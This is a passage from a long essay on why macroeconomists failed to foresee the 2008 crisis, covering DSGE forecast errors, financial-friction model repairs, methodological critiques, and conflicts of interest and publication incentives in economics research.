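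Some economists had added financial frictions to their models before the crisis. A financial friction is any feature of lending, such as a collateral limit or a bank's weak balance sheet, that lets trouble in finance reduce output. Matteo Iacoviello's 2005 model even tied borrowing to house values. Christiano and Eichenbaum, who have a stake in the question because they helped build the model that Smets and Wouters extended, give two reasons why most modellers left frictions out. Recessions in the United States and western Europe since 1945 had not seemed to start in finance, and the frictions that economists had tried made little difference to the results.

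The first reason is believable, though a modeller who had looked at the 1930s might have chosen differently. Christiano and colleagues support the second with three studies, but two of those appeared in 2013 and 2016, too late to have guided anyone in 2006.

### Was the error too large to be bad luck?

A forecaster who gives a range will sometimes see the outcome fall outside it, so a miss alone does not prove a fault. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has published figures that let outsiders judge how far off its forecasts were. In *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession*, Potter (2011) reviewed the predictions the Bank's research staff made between 2007 and 2010 and compared their errors with those American forecasters typically made between 1986 and 2006 (1986 to 2007 for unemployment).

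| | Growth of output in 2008 | Unemployment at the end of 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of forecast | October 2007 | April 2008 |
| Where the outcome should fall 70 percent of the time | Within 1.3 points of the forecast | Within 0.7 points of the forecast |
| Forecast and outcome | 2.6 percent forecast, −3.3 percent actual | 4.4 points higher than forecast |
| Error in standard deviations | Nearly 5 | About 6 |

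A standard deviation measures the typical size of an error, and on a bell curve about 70 percent of errors are smaller than one standard deviation. Potter puts the unemployment error at six, and the same arithmetic produces the figure for output. On a bell curve, an error of six standard deviations in the bad direction has a probability of about one in a billion, but Potter warned that the bell curve was the wrong assumption. Statisticians first put growth in 2008 only slightly below zero, and their later revisions made the output forecast look worse. They hardly revise unemployment figures, so unemployment is the fairer comparison. The staff's inflation forecasts were about as accurate as usual.

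These numbers rule out ordinary bad luck only if the ranges were right, and the ranges came from the Great Moderation, an unusually calm period that began in the mid-1980s. Christiano and colleagues think that a country like the United States has a major financial crisis two or three times a century. At that rate, a period of 21 years is more likely than not to contain none, and forecasters can learn almost nothing from its errors about how bad a crisis year can be. A forecaster who knew the long-run rate would still have predicted growth for 2008, because the chance of a crisis in any one year is only 2 or 3 percent, and would have missed the crisis through bad luck. The mistake was to treat it as a one-in-a-billion event. Ng and Tambalotti (2012), in *The Great Moderation, Forecast Uncertainty, and the Great Recession*, set out to measure how much the calm years had contributed to that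 mistake.

The staff also made their own risk estimates, which are a better test. They measured a recession's depth by its worst four consecutive quarters, and by that measure output fell about 5 percent in 2008–09. In April 2008, a month after the rescue of Bear Stearns, their bad scenarios were still no worse than the mild recessions of the Great Moderation. Their estimated probability of a recession as deep as the real one did not pass 15 percent until that autumn. When the Harvard economist Robert Barro saw such figures, he pointed out that share prices had fallen about as far as they had in countries that went on to suffer depressions. Once the staff allowed for that information, which was in the newspapers, the probability rose to about one half.

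But these were staff forecasts, not the output of a DSGE model, and much of what Potter blames has little to do with equations. His colleagues had looked for convincing evidence that houses were overpriced, found none, and played down the danger. Potter thinks they should have taken it seriously on much weaker evidence. In a reply to readers he added that Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, had challenged an assumption behind that research at a meeting in June 2005. He also faulted the staff for neglecting new kinds of mortgage finance, partly because they trusted markets to be efficient, and for underestimating how much financial trouble could hurt the rest of the economy. Potter considered complacency a bigger failing than any of these. In an interview with YPFS (2022), the Yale Program on Financial Stability, he recalled too much confidence inside the bank and said that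 its researchers had not worked productively enough with bank supervisors.

Anyone repeating this exercise should follow the method Alessi, Ghysels and colleagues used in *Central Bank Macroeconomic Forecasting during the Global Financial Crisis* (2014). They examined the dated forecasts of the New York Fed and the European Central Bank, both single figures and whole probability distributions. Potter and Richard Peach were among the co-authors, and Peach had also co-written the housing research that Greenspan had questioned, so an outside auditor would have to check the paper's conclusions.

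### Would a repaired model have done better?

Ben Bernanke, Mark Gertler and Simon Gilchrist published the most influential financial repair in 1999, seven years before Bernanke became chairman of the Federal Reserve. Their mechanism, the financial accelerator, works through the wealth of business owners. An entrepreneur buys buildings and machinery partly with savings and partly with a bank loan. Some entrepreneurs will default, so the bank charges all of them a spread over the safe interest rate, and the spread is larger for those who have borrowed more relative to their wealth.

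Take a firm with capital worth 100, of which it has borrowed 60 and owns 40. If the price of capital falls by a tenth, the capital is worth 90, the debt is still 60, and the owner's share drops by a quarter to 30. The firm now looks riskier, so it pays a higher spread and invests less. When many firms do this at once, the price of capital falls again and the cycle repeats. In simplified symbols, this mechanism adds one relation to the model:

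$$E_t[R^k_{t+1} - R_t] = b_t + \zeta\,(q_t + k_t - n_t) + \omega_t$$

The left side is the extra return that investment in capital must earn above the safe rate. The price of capital is $q$, its quantity is $k$ and the owners' wealth is $n$, so the bracket measures how heavily firms have borrowed. A rise in $\omega$ means that outcomes for individual entrepreneurs have become more uncertain. Setting $\zeta$ and $\omega$ to zero switches off the accelerator and restores the old model. Even with the accelerator on, only the entrepreneurs can default. The banks spread their risks over many loans and never fail, so the model cannot represent a failure like that of Lehman Brothers.

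Del Negro and colleagues added this mechanism to the Smets–Wouters model and used it to forecast the economy as if the date were 31 December 2008. They estimated the model on data from 1964 to September 2008. Then they gave it the central bank's interest rate for the last quarter of 2008 and the spread that quarter between the yields on medium-grade corporate bonds and ten-year government bonds. That spread had jumped after Lehman failed. The model forecast a sharp fall in output and a very slow recovery. Its forecast for the level of output in the third quarter of 2012, almost four years ahead, was remarkably close to what happened.

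They were mainly responding to a different complaint. Several economists had argued that models of this family must predict falling prices whenever unemployment stays high, but prices had kept rising after 2009. The repaired model forecast inflation of around 1 percent a year, which was somewhat too low over the whole period but did not imply a lasting fall in prices. An older kind of inflation equation, without forward-looking firms, predicted that prices would fall by about 2 percent a year even with the actual unemployment figures as input.

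They also checked whether the model had been right for the wrong reason. It had badly overestimated firms' marginal costs, which should have made its inflation forecast inaccurate. When they used firms' actual costs instead, the forecast dropped only modestly, because firms in the model expect costs to recover eventually. This is a good check that few authors volunteer. The forecasts used data that statisticians had revised by 2012, but two of the three economists had run a similar exercise with unrevised data and found nearly the same results.

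Their experiment shows that economists could have built a model before 2008 that would have described the damage fairly well once credit had seized up, but not that such a model would have given any warning. The last quarter of 2008 was the worst of the recession, and by December it was obvious that the recession would be severe. The cause also came from outside the model. As Angry Bear's *Comment on Del Negro, Giannoni & Schorfheide (2014)* pointed out, lenders demand higher spreads when $\omega$ rises, but nothing in the model explains the rise. Spreads were low in 2006, so the same model would have had no rise in spreads to work from. Colander and colleagues' critique called for a model that would have raised an alarm from 2006 data, and that test has still not been met.

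Another difficulty is that the economists who chose the repair already knew that spreads had turned out to matter. Every part of the repaired model was in print by 2008, but so were many other possible repairs, and most modellers then thought this one made little difference. The economist Storm complains of a "Ptolemaic proliferation" of models since the crisis, each explaining the crash with a different and often tiny friction. If economists tried twenty unrelated repairs, and each had a one in ten chance of matching the crisis by luck, there would be about an 88 percent chance that at least one matched. One reported success is therefore weak evidence until readers know how many other repairs economists tried and dropped.

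Forecasts made with a repaired model before the outcome was known are better evidence than those made afterward. The New York Fed has used a DSGE model with financial frictions, and Liberty Street Economics' *Forecasts of the Lost Recovery* (2018) compares its forecasts in the years after the recession with those of private forecasters and the Federal Reserve's own policymakers. The model did about as well as the private forecasters, and on growth it did quite a bit better than the median forecast of the policymakers, who kept expecting a faster recovery. According to Christiano and colleagues, the study behind the comparison attributes the model's performance to the financial frictions. Del Negro and Giannoni helped write that study and so were evaluating their own model, but they could not have chosen it to fit a recovery that had yet to happen. The comparison is the best evidence that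 the repair captured something real, at least about how economies recover.

### Is the method unsound?

The econometricians David Hendry and Grayham Mizon think adding banks to the models would not be enough. They argue in VoxEU's *Why DSGEs crash during crises* that the mathematics inside every DSGE model breaks down when the economy changes unexpectedly.

Their argument starts from the way modellers solve the demand equation. Spending today depends on expected spending next quarter, which depends on what people will then expect for the quarter after that. To get anywhere, the modeller has to replace an expectation about a future expectation with a simple expectation:

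$$E_t\big[E_{t+1}[y_{t+2}]\big] = E_t[y_{t+2}]$$

This is the law of iterated expectations, which means that people cannot predict in which direction they will change their minds. The proof assumes that the probabilities stay the same from one quarter to the next. In Hendry and Mizon's example, someone who knows that a coin is fair expects the chance of heads tomorrow to be 50 percent. If a trickster swaps it overnight for one that lands heads 60 percent of the time, that expectation will be wrong in the same direction until the person has seen enough tosses to notice.

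Hendry and Mizon distinguish shifts in the odds from ordinary randomness, where the outcome is unknown but the odds are known. To show that such shifts are common, they divide British unemployment since 1860 into four periods with very different averages. A forecaster in the 1960s who relied on the low post-war average would have been badly wrong about the 1980s. In a DSGE model, a shift damages more than the forecast, because the model's imaginary households and firms also plan using the wrong odds, and the modeller wrongly assumes that their mistakes average out to zero. Hendry and Mizon compare this to a fire station that burns down whenever a fire breaks out.

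Long and Variable's *[nerdy] Reply to Hendry and Mizon*, a post on a specialist blog, objects that Hendry and Mizon criticise only models with fixed parameters, and that economists also have DSGE models in which parameters and the size of shocks change over time. Such models help with gradual changes, or with kinds of change the modeller has already described, but less with a change that nobody thought to include.

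Hendry and Mizon's logic is right, but they do not say how large the resulting errors are. A sudden shift makes nearly every forecast fail, including those from the plain statistical models that critics often prefer, so a missed turning point in 2008 does not show that DSGE models in particular were at fault. Performance after the shift is a better test, and the record there is mixed. The New York Fed's model performed competitively. The Bank of England had adopted a DSGE-based model in 2004, and Hendry and Muellbauer (2017), in *The future of macroeconomics*, judge that it clearly failed both during the crisis and afterwards. Both banks used the disputed mathematics, but the New York model included financial frictions. In Central Banking's *David Hendry and John Muellbauer on empirical macro*, one of the two economists complained that central banks' models before the crisis had left out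 credit, asset prices and housing. The contrast suggests that a missing mechanism did more harm than the mathematics, but the evidence is thin because it comes from only two models, which covered different countries and differed in many other ways.

Hendry and Mizon built an artificial economy of two equations and changed its parameters in several different combinations. Each time, the economy fell and recovered in nearly the same V shape, which also resembled British output in the recession. Reproducing the shape of a crash is therefore not enough to identify its cause, whether the model is the repaired model of 2008 or one of its rivals.

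Paul Krugman, who had already made the complaint about mathematical beauty in 2009, added a more practical criticism in 2018. He said that central banks in the crisis often fell back on IS–LM, a simple framework from the 1930s that relates interest rates to output and that researchers had not taken seriously for decades. If so, the elaborate models were of little use to policymakers when they most needed help. But the standard version of IS–LM doesn't include bank failures either, so it would have given no more warning.

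In a 2016 paper on identification, Paul Romer, who later won a Nobel prize, attacked the way economists estimate the models. Identification is the problem of telling causes apart when several explanations fit the data. If the price of bread and the amount sold both rise, people probably want more bread, but one can't say how much more without an assumption about the bakers. A DSGE model needs many such assumptions. Romer thought they had become no more believable since the 1970s and were now much harder to see, according to the extracts in *The Trouble with Macroeconomics*, a blog post named after his paper. He was especially suspicious of priors, the modeller's beliefs about each parameter before looking at the data. When the data contain no information about a parameter, the estimate just repeats the prior but looks like a finding. He also objected, in the abstract reproduced by Equitable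 Growth's *Must-Read*, that the models explain booms and slumps by "imaginary causal forces" that no person's actions affect, a criticism that is easy to make of the shocks $b$ and $\omega$.

In *Thoughts on "The Trouble with Macroeconomics"* (2016), Narayana Kocherlakota, a former head of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, largely agreed with Romer on method. He wrote that many essential features of the models have little grounding in evidence. He found Romer's account of how macroeconomists behave as a group less persuasive.

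Christiano and colleagues defend priors as a way to bring in evidence from individual firms and households, and they recommend publishing each prior beside the final estimate so that readers can see what the data contributed. For example, if a model fits only when firms change prices every two years on average, they think modellers should count that against it, because real firms change prices far more often. Their own model puts the interval at 2.3 quarters. In Del Negro and colleagues' repaired model, firms rethink their prices every 7.7 quarters, or nearly two years, and the successful inflation forecast depends on that interval. Del Negro and colleagues reply that firms still adjust prices in line with past inflation in the meantime. Even so, two leading versions of the same model differ more than threefold on how often firms rethink their prices, which supports Romer.

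In their wider defence of the models, Christiano and colleagues accept that the models gave no sign of the growing danger. They blame a failure across economics to notice how large and fragile the shadow banks had become. These were lenders that lacked the usual safety net and funded long-term assets with short-term debt. Christiano and colleagues doubt that future models will predict the next crisis, but they defend using DSGE models to compare policies. Nobody can run experiments on whole economies, so a central banker who wants to know what a rate cut would do needs a model in which the effects on households, firms and prices are consistent with one another. Critics can also find the faults in a DSGE model easily, because its assumptions are written down. In a harsher 2017 draft, they called people who dislike such models dilettantes, which Noahpinion's *The cackling cartoon villain defense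 of DSGE* (2017) quoted with dismay.

Christiano and colleagues are persuasive against critics such as Joseph Stiglitz, who had claimed that pre-crisis models contained no financial frictions, because they can list several that did. But if the tools were already available, the fault lay with economists who judged them unimportant, and no change of method would have fixed that. Their argument is weaker when they point to central banks' continued use of the models as a market test, since central banks were using them in 2007 too.

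### What changed in the models

One change economists made was to add financial frictions, as in the New York Fed's model. They have since moved from modelling borrowers to modelling the banks themselves. Christiano and colleagues describe a model by Mark Gertler and Nobuhiro Kiyotaki in which shadow banks must keep renewing short-term loans. Suppose the banks have assets worth 120 and debts of 100. If all lenders refused to renew at once, the banks would have to sell everything cheaply, but they could still repay, so no lender has a reason to run. Now suppose the assets lose 10 in value. The banks are still solvent at 110, but a rushed sale would bring in only 95. Each lender now has a reason to refuse if the others might, so a small loss has made a panic possible. The old linear models had no such tipping point. In principle, an economist could use this kind of model to estimate how close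 a banking system is to that point, which is nearer to the warning people wanted in 2006. Its defenders say it is still at an early stage, and it assumes, implausibly, that people know the odds of a panic.

Economists also began to replace the representative household with many unequal ones. In the model that Greg Kaplan, Benjamin Moll and Giovanni Violante published in 2018, households face income risks that they cannot insure against, and many cannot borrow. In the old model, a rate cut leads the household to spend more because saving earns less. Only a small group reacts that way in the new model, and most of the effect comes later, as their spending raises other people's incomes. Naked Capitalism's *Why Central Bank Models Failed and How to Repair Them* (2016) notes that in the three economists' earlier work, even quite wealthy households may live from one pay cheque to the next. The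 change answers the old complaint about representative agents but does not by itself add bank runs to the model.

Central banks now tend to use several models together, which protects against a mistake in one model provided the others don't share it. Before each interest-rate meeting, staff at the Federal Reserve prepare a forecast, then use one or more models, such as the DSGE models SIGMA and EDO, to work out what would happen if, say, the oil price fell. They also set out about three policy options and the likely effects of each. Policymakers can overrule all of this.

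Olivier Blanchard, the IMF's former chief economist, wanted the same variety in research. In the passage that Equitable Growth quotes, he reduces the basic model to demand, price-setting and the interest-rate rule, and calls at least the first two badly flawed. But in *Do DSGE Models Have a Future?* (2016), he argued that such models could improve and would be central to macroeconomics if their builders drew on more outside research and left room for other approaches. The economist Simon Wren-Lewis agreed in Mainly Macro's *Blanchard on DSGE* (2016) that the problem was the models' dominance, not their existence.

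The largest joint effort was the Rebuilding Macroeconomic Theory Project, which David Vines and Samuel Wills ran from Oxford. Bruegel's *Did Economics Fail?* (2018) reports that its contributors included Blanchard, Krugman, Stiglitz and Wren-Lewis, so the project was not limited to defenders of the existing models. *Rebuilding macroeconomic theory* (Vines and Wills, 2018) drew four recommendations from it: emphasise financial frictions, limit the assumption that people form expectations rationally, include unequal households, and find better foundations for how people and firms behave. It expected gradual change rather than a revolution. *The rebuilding macroeconomic theory project part II* (Vines and Wills, 2020) called for models in which an economy can settle in a bad state as well as a good one, and advised economists to start with models simple enough to sketch on paper before building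 large ones. This goes further than the 2018 recommendations, which would fix faults that the crisis had exposed, because it drops the assumption that an economy always returns to the same path.

### How to separate luck, a missing mechanism and an unsound method

The same tests work for any field whose members forecast with explicit models, and for many whose members reason more loosely. The order of the tests matters, because an auditor who begins with the method will find faults in it whether or not those faults caused the failure.

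1. **Measure the surprise.** Collect the forecasts as people issued them, with their ranges or probabilities. If they gave none, work out a range from past errors, and include the worst periods on record as well as the recent calm.

2. **Look for a pattern in the misses.** Bad luck scatters errors on both sides of the forecasts, and about as many fall outside the ranges as the forecasters had allowed for. If nearly all the errors lie on one side, the forecasters probably share a fault. Be careful when counting, since sixty countries in the same world recession are closer to one case than to sixty.

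3. **Try the repairs, including the ones that fail.** List every repair that was in print before the event and report how each performs, next to the original model. Start each run twice, once from a date before the trouble was visible and once from a date after it. A repair that helps only from the later date explains how the damage spread, and someone still has to explain where it came from. Then run the best repairs on other crises and on quiet years, to count the false alarms.

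4. **Put the method on trial where the mechanism is present.** If models that already contain the missing part keep failing, and a plain statistical model does better with the same data, the method itself is suspect. Artificial data help here because the auditor knows the truth behind them. McDonald and Shalizi (2022), in *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective*, used the Smets–Wouters model to generate data and then tried to estimate the model again from its own output. A method that cannot recover the right answer under those conditions has little hope with real economies.

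5. **Find out what people did with the model.** Ask which warnings they had outside it, which assumptions they supplied by hand, and who questioned them. A better model would have done little for the New York Fed's staff in 2005 if they had fed it their own conclusion that house prices were sound.

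## Examining money, careers and publication in economics

Most macroeconomists before 2008 left banks out of their models, and many had honest scientific reasons. An auditor should still ask what kind of work got economists paid, published and promoted, because incentives can lead a whole profession of honest people to the same mistake.

### How honest researchers come to share an error

Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, compare researchers with regulators, who can favour large companies without taking bribes. Researchers can likewise favour a sponsor without faking anything. Research involves many judgement calls, and people who hope for a certain result tend to accept the choices that lead to it and question the others, a tendency called motivated reasoning.

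Incentives can also influence research before any analysis begins. An employer can assign the question, and a company that owns the data can decide who sees it. The economist Luigi Zingales, one of Barrios's co-authors, has argued that access to a private dataset can make a researcher's career. An economist who hopes to get more data from a company therefore has a reason not to embarrass it.

What economists withheld is the hardest thing for an audit to detect. The IMF economists who feared for their careers left few written traces of what they held back, and a researcher who abandons an awkward result may leave none. Suppose a policy raises output by 1 percent, and a hundred teams estimate the effect honestly, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the teams abandon every estimate below 2 percent as unconvincing, about 16 papers will appear,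 and their average estimate will be about 2.5 percent. Readers who trust those papers will think the policy is two and a half times as strong as it is, even though no team lied.

### Undisclosed ties to finance

Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein (2012), in *Dangerous interconnectedness*, examined 19 prominent academic financial economists who had joined either the Squam Lake Working Group or a task force linked to the Pew Charitable Trusts, both of which proposed financial reforms after the crisis. The study looked for their ties to banks, funds, rating agencies and similar firms in online CVs and media archives. This method works well for founders and board members but badly for consultants, whose work is visible only if they or their clients mention it, so it probably undercounts ties.

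Fifteen of the 19 economists had worked with private financial institutions between 2005 and 2009, eight of them with two or more. Three had co-founded financial firms and nine sat on boards. Thirteen of the 15 never mentioned a tie in any of the academic papers that Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein checked. Eleven of the 15 had also written for the general media, given interviews or testified, and eight of those 11 never mentioned a tie when they did. Reuters checked 96 testimonies that academics gave to two congressional committees between late 2008 and early 2010, and found that in almost a third of cases they had not disclosed their financial affiliations.

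Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein did not judge whether each article was related to the author's outside work, so some of the missing disclosures may not have mattered. They also did not test whether economists with outside ties gave fewer warnings before 2008, a comparison that is necessary for auditing the forecasting failure.

They scored how strictly each economist wanted to regulate finance, on a scale up to 100. By their figures for individual positions, the 15 economists with ties average about 11 and the four without average 12. Four people are too few for a reliable comparison, and the authors say their sample is too small to show whether money affected opinions, but the scores give no sign that it did. The sharp contrast in the paper is between these economists and a more left-leaning group that scored 92, which Epstein helped coordinate.

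Charles Ferguson's Academy Award-winning documentary *Inside Job* brought the issue to a wide audience and named individual economists. Larry Summers, a long-standing advocate of financial deregulation, earned more than $20 million from the financial sector between 2001 and 2008, though he told Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein that he had disclosed these connections. Glenn Hubbard, who chaired George W. Bush's Council of Economic Advisers, received $100,000 from the defence for testifying in the case of two Bear Stearns executives charged with fraud. The film also discussed Mishkin's work on Iceland, as In These Times' *The Secret Life of Economists* recounts.

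Ferguson, in The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Larry Summers and the Subversion of Economics*, called the profession almost "a support group for financial services" and other industries that depend on government policy. His examples prove that some economists received large payments, but they don't show how common such payments were across the profession, or whether firms changed economists' minds or simply hired those who already agreed with them. Rajan, whose own warning the IMF had failed to follow up, suggested in Project Syndicate's *Why Did Economists Not Foresee the Crisis?* that the reason might be far more mundane than corruption, and therefore more worrying. Economists with no known ties to finance missed the crisis too, which supports his view.

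### The disclosure rules of 2012

Almost 300 economists wrote to the American Economic Association (AEA) to ask for a code of conduct, and the AEA set up a committee. On 5 January 2012 the American Economic Association (2012) adopted new disclosure rules for its journals. According to Bruegel's *Ethical economists* (2012), they applied to submissions from 1 July. Each author must state:

- who paid for the research, or that nobody did;
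- every interested party that has given the author $10,000 or more in total over the past three years, including help in kind such as access to data;
- any position, paid or unpaid, as an officer, director or board member of an organisation with a stake in the subject;
- the same ties for close relatives and partners;
- whether anyone else had the right to review the paper before it circulated.

An interested party is anyone with a financial, ideological or political stake in the article. The American Economic Association's *Disclosure Examples* explains that an author writing on family planning need not reveal religious beliefs, but an author writing on taxes must name a pro-market foundation that has funded some of their other work.

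The American Economic Association's current *Disclosure Policy* covers a broad range of ties but requires authors to disclose them in only a few places. The AEA urges but does not require economists to follow the same rules in newspaper columns, broadcasts and testimony to legislators, where Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein thought the conflict was clearest. Editors may withdraw their acceptance of a paper or publish a note about a violation, but the AEA does not license economists and can't stop anyone from practising.

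Evidence on compliance is mostly indirect, partly because outsiders can't spot an omission without the payment records. Publicity had some effect before the rules existed. By early 2011, ten of the 19 economists had posted disclosure statements on their academic web pages. Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein found that the economists' average disclosure rate in academic papers from those months was 28 percent, but only 3 percent without one joint Squam Lake paper that had disclosed for everyone. In that paper, the group also reported that one member had stayed out of its deliberations because of a tie to an affected firm.

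Barrios and colleagues later reviewed disclosures in the *American Economic Review*, the AEA's main journal, from 2019 to 2023. They classed 39 percent of papers as potentially conflicted, under a broad definition that includes using data whose owner controls access. The rules have therefore put a good deal on record, yet only 2 percent of the economists they surveyed thought that academic economists disclosed their conflicts appropriately. The survey collected opinions about colleagues and did not count violations, but economists are well placed to know their profession's habits. Kate M. Conlow adds that readers of AEA journals have to download the statements separately in a zipped file, so many probably never see them.

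Readers who do learn of a conflict of interest react strongly. Barrios and colleagues described research findings to economists and members of the public, then revealed a randomly chosen conflict and asked how it changed their trust. On average, trust fell by somewhat over a quarter. A consulting fee of $10,000 cut trust by 37 percent, and one of $1 million by only 44 percent. *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?* found a similar reaction in medicine, using citations rather than a survey. When a journal's new policy led an author to disclose a conflict, other researchers cited that author's earlier article less. Neither result shows whether readers discount conflicted research by the right amount.

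### Does an employer's interest change the findings?

Medicine has the longest record of research on conflicts of interest. Barrios and colleagues pooled reviews published between 1998 and 2023 and found that industry-sponsored studies were 1.4 times as likely as others to report a significant result that favoured the sponsor. Among observational studies the odds were 22 times higher, while randomised trials showed a much smaller difference. Randomised trials leave researchers fewer choices, so this pattern is consistent with bias entering through judgement calls. Macroeconomists can rarely run such trials. But a conflict does not always produce bias. In *Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?*, DellaVigna and Hermle (2014) found no bias in film reviews by outlets that shared an owner with a film studio.

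The best-known test in macroeconomics concerns quantitative easing (QE), in which a central bank buys large quantities of bonds to support the economy. Central banks turned to it after the 2008 crisis, and their own economists wrote much of the research on whether it worked. Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2021), in *Fifty shades of QE*, collected 54 studies of QE's effects in the United States, Britain and the euro area and recorded each study's main estimate.

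| | Papers with a central bank author | Papers without one |
|---|---|---|
| Average peak effect on output | 1.75 percent | 1.00 percent |
| Average peak effect on prices | 1.79 percent | 0.54 percent |
| Share with a statistically significant effect on output | 100 percent | 50 percent |
| Share with a statistically significant effect on prices | 89 percent | 75 percent |

Fabo and colleagues then controlled for the country studied and for the number and experience of the authors. Papers written wholly by central bankers still reported a peak effect on output 0.72 points larger than papers by academics. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 8 or 9 times in a hundred. For prices, the gap was 1.28 points, which would arise by chance about once in a hundred times. Central bankers were more likely to use DSGE models, but the gap in reported effects remained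 when papers using the same type of model were compared. Central bankers also used more favourable adjectives in their abstracts.

To find out why, they followed the careers of the central bankers. Authors who had reported larger effects on output later advanced further. An increase of one standard deviation in the estimate was associated with a gain of about half a rank, such as half the step from economist to senior economist. This evidence is suggestive but fragile, because it rests on 27 people, it disappears when authors with no recorded career change enter the sample, and there is no such link for estimates of inflation. Hard work could also explain both the stronger results and the promotions.

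They also surveyed research heads at 24 central banks. Managers reviewed every draft paper at nine of the banks, and 18 banks could at least sometimes refuse to release a paper because its results were "not robust or not significant". Holding back insignificant results could produce much of the gap in the table, even if none of a bank's economists slanted a finding. However, many of the surveyed banks employed none of the authors in the sample.

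The leaders of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, opposed QE in the euro area, and its economists found an average effect on output 0.88 points smaller than academics did. If central bankers reported larger effects merely because they understood QE better, the Bundesbank's economists should have reported them too. Only two of their papers covered output, so this evidence is suggestive and more cases are needed. The smaller estimates could reflect managers' influence or economists choosing an employer who shares their views.

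Weale and Wieladek (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, challenged the statistics. The usual regression method squares each error, so a few extreme estimates can drive the result, and in this sample the extreme estimates came from central banks. With methods that give them less weight, the gap shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant, though the difference in tone remained. Both men were working at the Bank of England when they wrote one of the papers in the sample.

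Fabo, Jancokova and colleagues (2023) replied under the original title that the extreme estimates were not mistakes. They came from competent papers, two of which had 741 and 316 citations, and leading central bankers had quoted several in speeches. The gap was also positive across the range of estimates, from 0.77 points near the bottom to 1.87 near the top for the peak effect on output, but most of these differences were not statistically significant. The point about influence matters if an auditor wants to know what policymakers heard, because the most quoted papers should then count heavily. But Weale and Wieladek asked whether working for a central bank shifts a typical economist's findings. A few famous papers should not decide that question, and the evidence for such a shift is weak.

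A much larger comparison points the other way. In *Interest rate hikes are less powerful in reducing inflation than conventional wisdom*, Enzinger, Gechert and colleagues gathered 409 studies of ordinary interest-rate changes and found that central bank authors reported about the same effects as everyone else. Perhaps employers care more about findings on a new and disputed policy like QE. But Enzinger and colleagues did find a large distortion in the work of both central bankers and academics. Taken at face value, the studies imply that a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates cuts output by about 1 percent. After Enzinger and colleagues corrected for the tendency to publish statistically significant results with the expected sign, the estimated fall was less than half a percent.

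### The power of five journals

Academic economists have to publish, and five journals carry exceptional weight: the *American Economic Review*, *Econometrica*, the *Journal of Political Economy*, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* and the *Review of Economic Studies*. In *Publishing and Promotion in Economics* (2020), James Heckman and Sidharth Moktan traced the careers of tenure-track economists hired by the 35 leading US departments. They found that publishing in the five journals strongly influenced who received tenure, a permanent post. Yet a substantial share of the most influential research had appeared elsewhere, so Heckman and Moktan judged publication in the five journals an unreliable test of talent that rewards careerism over creativity.

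Critics argue that this narrows research. A young economist has only a few years before the tenure decision, so a slow project on an unfashionable subject is risky if the editors of the five journals are unlikely to want it. Before 2008, someone who thought shadow banks mattered had to weigh that risk, even if no editor had rejected a paper on them. According to Conlow, Zingales argues that pro-business findings are published more often, partly because of the preferences of editors and referees, some of whom work for industry.

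Strict gatekeeping has a serious case in its favor. A tenure committee cannot judge work in every specialty, and without outside referees its members might promote their friends. Strict referees also catch errors, and without a common standard researchers would struggle to tell a neglected insight from a bad paper. Abolishing the hierarchy could give more power to famous names and large departments.

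The interest-rate studies suggest that strict refereeing does not remove the bias. Enzinger and colleagues found that papers in top journals tended to report larger effects and showed stronger publication bias. When they corrected for that bias and included only top-journal papers that did not use an older method, the average peak effect on output was about 0.45 percent, compared with about 0.25 percent for the whole literature. Better methods may explain some of that difference, but even the higher figure is less than half of the uncorrected 1 percent, so editors of top journals seem to prefer striking or expected results too. Committees could still expect strict refereeing while giving full credit for strong work in specialist journals, which would reduce the pressure to please the same few editors.

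### Records to request and comparisons to make

An auditor needs records from before the failure, since people may have changed both their ties and their opinions afterwards.

1. Ask leading researchers for their consulting contracts, board seats, grants and shareholdings, and check the answers against the payers' records where possible. Then compare the forecasts of people with and without ties who worked on the same question. If both groups were equally wrong, money is unlikely to be the main cause.

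2. Ask employers for lists of projects started, drafts refused and the reasons. Compare the findings that they released with those that they held back. Look also for an employer whose interest ran the other way, as the Bundesbank's did. The same comparison would suit alignment researchers whom AI companies employ.

3. Ask who owned the data, who could refuse access and who could review a paper before release. Compare results from private data with results from public data on the same question.

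4. Ask for promotion files, including those of people who left. Compare researchers of similar ability and output who reached welcome and unwelcome conclusions.

5. Ask journals for rejected submissions as well as accepted ones, and compare acceptance rates for papers that referees rated equally but whose results pointed in opposite directions. If editors refuse, test the published estimates for missing results, as Enzinger and colleagues did.

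Disclosure helps with the first of these and a little with the third. It doesn't recover a paper that a manager blocked or a question that nobody dared to ask. A reader who learns that an author consulted for a bank still can't tell how much that work affected the result, and when most experts on a subject have similar ties, there may be no independent paper to read instead. Barrios and colleagues add that distrust of the system also hurts researchers who have no conflicts, because readers doubt their statements too.

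Removing a tie does more for trust. In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, trust fell by 52 percent when a company that supplied data kept the right to review the results, and rose by 12 percent when it waived that right. According to Chicago Booth's *Conflicts of Interest Erode Trust in Research*, they want reviewers, promotion committees and courts to give conflicted papers less weight. But a fixed discount would penalise sound and biased papers alike, and their discount is based on readers' beliefs about bias. An auditor with funds would learn more by paying researchers without the tie to repeat the most influential studies.

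## Judging the people who gave warning

Some people warned of trouble before 2008 despite the risk to their careers. An auditor has to decide how much credit each of them deserves, because a profession that promotes lucky guessers will be no better prepared for the next crisis. Raghuram Rajan gave the best-known warning while he was the IMF's chief economist.

### Rajan at Jackson Hole

In August 2005, central bankers and economists met at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, to honour Alan Greenspan, who was about to retire from the Federal Reserve. Rajan spoke about how finance had changed in Greenspan's time. Wallace (2015), in *Finder of Financial Fault Lines*, reports that Rajan had expected to find that bigger markets had made banks safer, but the figures his staff assembled suggested the opposite.

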